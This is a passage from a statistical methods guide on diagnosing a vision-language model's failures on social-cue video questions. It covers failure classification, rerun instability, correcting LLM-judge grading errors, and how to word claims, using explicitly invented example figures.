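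This interval assumes that the clips are independent, which they may not be if several come from the same film. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Suppose our clips come in groups of four and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the interval widens to about 5.6 to 16.4 points.

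### Sorting the 140 failures

The second run splits the failures differently from the first table.

| What happened | Provisional class | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue wrong, and the true cue corrects the conclusion | Perception error or input loss | 50 | 36% |
| Cue right, and the conclusion stays wrong | Reasoning error | 54 | 39% |
| Cue wrong, and the conclusion stays wrong | Mixed error | 30 | 21% |
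| Cue right, but the conclusion becomes right | Unstable | 6 | 4% |

Going by the first table alone, 80 failures would be classed as perception errors. Correcting the cue was enough to fix 50 of them. In the other 30, the model also reasoned incorrectly or missed a second cue that the added sentence didn't mention. If the mixed errors are counted in both categories, 80 failures involved a wrong cue and 84 a wrong inference, so neither "mostly perception" nor "mostly reasoning" would describe the failures well.

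The six unstable cases are odd because the added sentence gave the model information it had apparently already read correctly. The answer may have changed by chance, or the sentence may have led the model to give more weight to a cue it had underrated. The judge model may also have marked a wrong cue answer as correct.

These groups are small enough for the choice of interval to matter. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the usual normal approximation gives intervals that are too narrow on small test sets, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For the six changed answers out of 60, the normal approximation gives 2% to 18% and the Wilson interval 5% to 20%. The Wilson interval is 28% to 44% for the share of failures that the true cue corrected and 31% to 47% for the share of reasoning errors, so the evaluator can't tell which is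 more common.

### Checking whether the cue arrived

A verified cue helps a model whether it misread the wince or never received the frames showing it. Suppose a person who sees only the frames the model received finds the cue in 32 of the 50 clips. Those 32 are perception errors, and the other 18 are input losses.

Swapping in a frame that shows the cue, without adding any text, might then correct 12 of the 18. In the other six, the model would probably have misread the cue even if the original frames had included it.

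So only 32 of the 140 failures, or 23%, are perception errors that the true cue alone corrected, compared with the apparent 57% in the first table. The 30 mixed errors need the same check, because some may combine a missing frame with a wrong inference.

### Estimating how many corrections were luck

Some of the 50 answers might have become correct on a second try without any help. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a coding model that had failed to fix a bug succeeded 29.8% of the time when it tried again. At that rate, retrying alone would have corrected about 24 of our 80 failures. But the rate varies a lot between tasks. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran failed tasks with teams of AI agents, and no method of rerunning the whole task corrected more than 6.9% of the failures, even with three attempts.

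Evidence on pictures and video is just as mixed. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was run repeatedly on 43 clips of children, 16% to 37% of the clips changed label between runs, depending on the set-up. By contrast, in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), where models followed paths in pictures, chance-corrected agreement between runs on which pictures the model got right was 0.64 to 0.96. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often answers change between runs for the model and clips being tested.

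In six of the 60 failures with a correct cue (10%), the model's answer became correct even though the added sentence contained nothing new. If the other 80 failures are equally unstable, we can roughly estimate that eight of the 50 corrections would have happened anyway.

The net gain of 11 points is more reliable than the count of 50. If the verified cues had no effect, the second run would on average spoil as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones, so luck tends to cancel out of the difference between 56 and 12, but not out of the 50. An evaluator who reruns only the failures can't cancel out luck this way, because the rerun includes no answers that were right the first time.

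A better design repeats each social question five times unchanged and five times with the verified cue, all in the same session. If the model is right in *r* of *R* unchanged runs on a clip, the estimated chance that two runs disagree is

$$\frac{2r(R-r)}{R(R-1)}$$

For a clip with three right answers out of five, this is 60%. Averaging over all the clips gives the rate at which answers change by themselves, and half of those changes should be from wrong to right. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that two or three runs were enough to estimate this kind of overall instability on programming problems.

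Classifying a single clip takes more runs. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, it has a one in eight chance of being wrong three times in a row and a one in 32 chance of being wrong five times in a row. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, isn't a good solution. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour, and even at temperature zero, Luan and colleagues' agents failed in the same way on only 68% of reruns.

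The evaluator shouldn't treat five runs on 400 clips as 2,000 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that doing so made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. Extra runs help more with estimating the gain than with estimating the 65%. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from rerunning them is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs removes much of the rerun noise.

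A third set of runs would add a placebo, such as a true sentence about the colour of the box, to check whether adding just any text helps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) list a placebo of the same length among their controls for claims about why an agent failed.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The 70% cue accuracy depends on the judge model. Suppose it passes 95% of correct readings but catches only 80% of misreadings. Using the correction for an imperfect judge, the true cue accuracy is

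$$\theta = \frac{0.70 + 0.80 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.75} \approx 66.7\%$$

As a check, if there are 267 correct readings and 133 misreadings, the judge passes about 253 of the correct readings and 27 of the misreadings, for a total of 280.

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Treating them as exact makes the interval too narrow, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out for medical tests. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds their uncertainty. With *p* for the observed pass rate, *q₁* for the share of correct readings passed, *q₀* for the share of misreadings caught, and *m₁* and *m₀* for the numbers of each that people have labelled,

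$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The 95% interval for cue accuracy is about 59% to 75% with 100 labelled examples of each kind, and about 54% to 80% with 20 of each.

The evaluator can apply the same correction separately to the clips with right conclusions and to those with wrong ones. Subtracting 20% of the clips in a group from the number that passed, then dividing the result by 0.75, gives the true number of correct readings in that group.

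| | As graded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cue right, conclusion right | 220 | 224 |
| Cue right, conclusion wrong | 60 | 43 |
| Cue wrong, conclusion right | 40 | 36 |
| Cue wrong, conclusion wrong | 80 | 97 |

The propagation gap grows from 45.2 to 57.0 points. Grading mistakes that are unrelated to the conclusion usually make an association look weaker. This problem is well known in epidemiology, and EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes it.

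The judge's mistakes can have the opposite effect if they depend on the model's conclusion. Suppose the judge sees the conclusion and catches 60% of misreadings in clips where it is right and 90% in the others. The judge would still catch about 79% overall, but the corrected gap would be 43.2 points, slightly smaller than the uncorrected one. The judge therefore shouldn't see the conclusion, and people should label examples from both groups of clips.

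*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly applying the same correction to two models can fail when a judge grades one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

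The judge's mistakes also affect the diagnosis. Of the 60 failures where the judge marked the cue as correct, about 19 are really misreadings. The model answered only six of the 60 correctly when given the true cue, so at least 13 of the 54 "reasoning errors" must be mixed errors, and all six "unstable" cases could be ordinary perception errors. There are only 140 failures, so the simplest remedy is to have people check the cue answers in all of them.

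### Order of work

1. Write a cue question and a social question for each clip, and have people agree on the answers. Decide on the error classes, the number of runs and the main comparison before testing the model.
2. Ask the questions without the picture, and set aside the clips that the model keeps getting right.
3. Save the frames the model receives, and have a person look for the cue in them.
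4. Ask the two questions in separate conversations and fill in the four outcomes.
5. Have people label a sample of cue answers to measure the judge's error rates.
6. Repeat the social questions unchanged, with the verified cue and with a placebo sentence, several times each and in the same session.
7. Sort the failures after people have checked the cue answers in them.
8. Where the conclusion stays wrong, look for further errors in the model's written reasoning and correct them one at a time, then together.
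9. Test the diagnosis with a repair for the suspected stage and a repair for the other stage.

### What to report

- The model version, test dates, prompts, frame rate, resolution and reasoning settings.
- The number of clips, how many films they come from, and how many clips the evaluator removed and why.
- How often people agreed about the cues and about the conclusions.
- The counts for all four outcomes, and how many answers the verified cue corrected and spoiled in each.
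- The scores without the picture, with the unchanged question and with the placebo.
- The paired gain with its interval, and how the interval allows for related clips and repeated runs.
- The judge's error rates, the number of examples behind them, and the results before and after correction.
- Whether each score describes these clips or clips like them.

The last item changes the size of the interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. As an estimate of accuracy on similar clips, our 65% has a margin of about 4.7 points either way. For these 400 clips alone, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency. If all 12 spoiled answers changed by chance, the standard error would be √12/400 and the margin about 1.7 points.

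### What each result lets an evaluator claim

A draft NIST guide also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to extend results beyond their scope, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An evaluator following that advice could report the invented results as follows.

| Result | Wording it permits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 80 failures with a wrong cue answer | "The judge marked the cue wrong in 80 of 140 failures" | "Perception caused 57% of the failures" |
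| Gain of 11 points | "Adding the verified cue raised accuracy by 11 points (95% interval 7.1 to 14.9)" | "Better vision would raise accuracy by 11 points" |
| 50 corrected failures | "The true cue was followed by a right answer in 50 of these 80 clips, some of them probably by chance" | "The model reasons well once it can see" |
| 18 cues missing from the frames | "A person couldn't find the cue in the frames for 18 of the 50 clips" | "The model can't read brief expressions" |
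| 54 failures with a correct cue answer | "The conclusion stayed wrong when the model had the cue in words" | "The model can't understand people" |
| 6 unstable failures | "Six answers changed for reasons we haven't established" | "The verified cue corrected six reasoning errors" |
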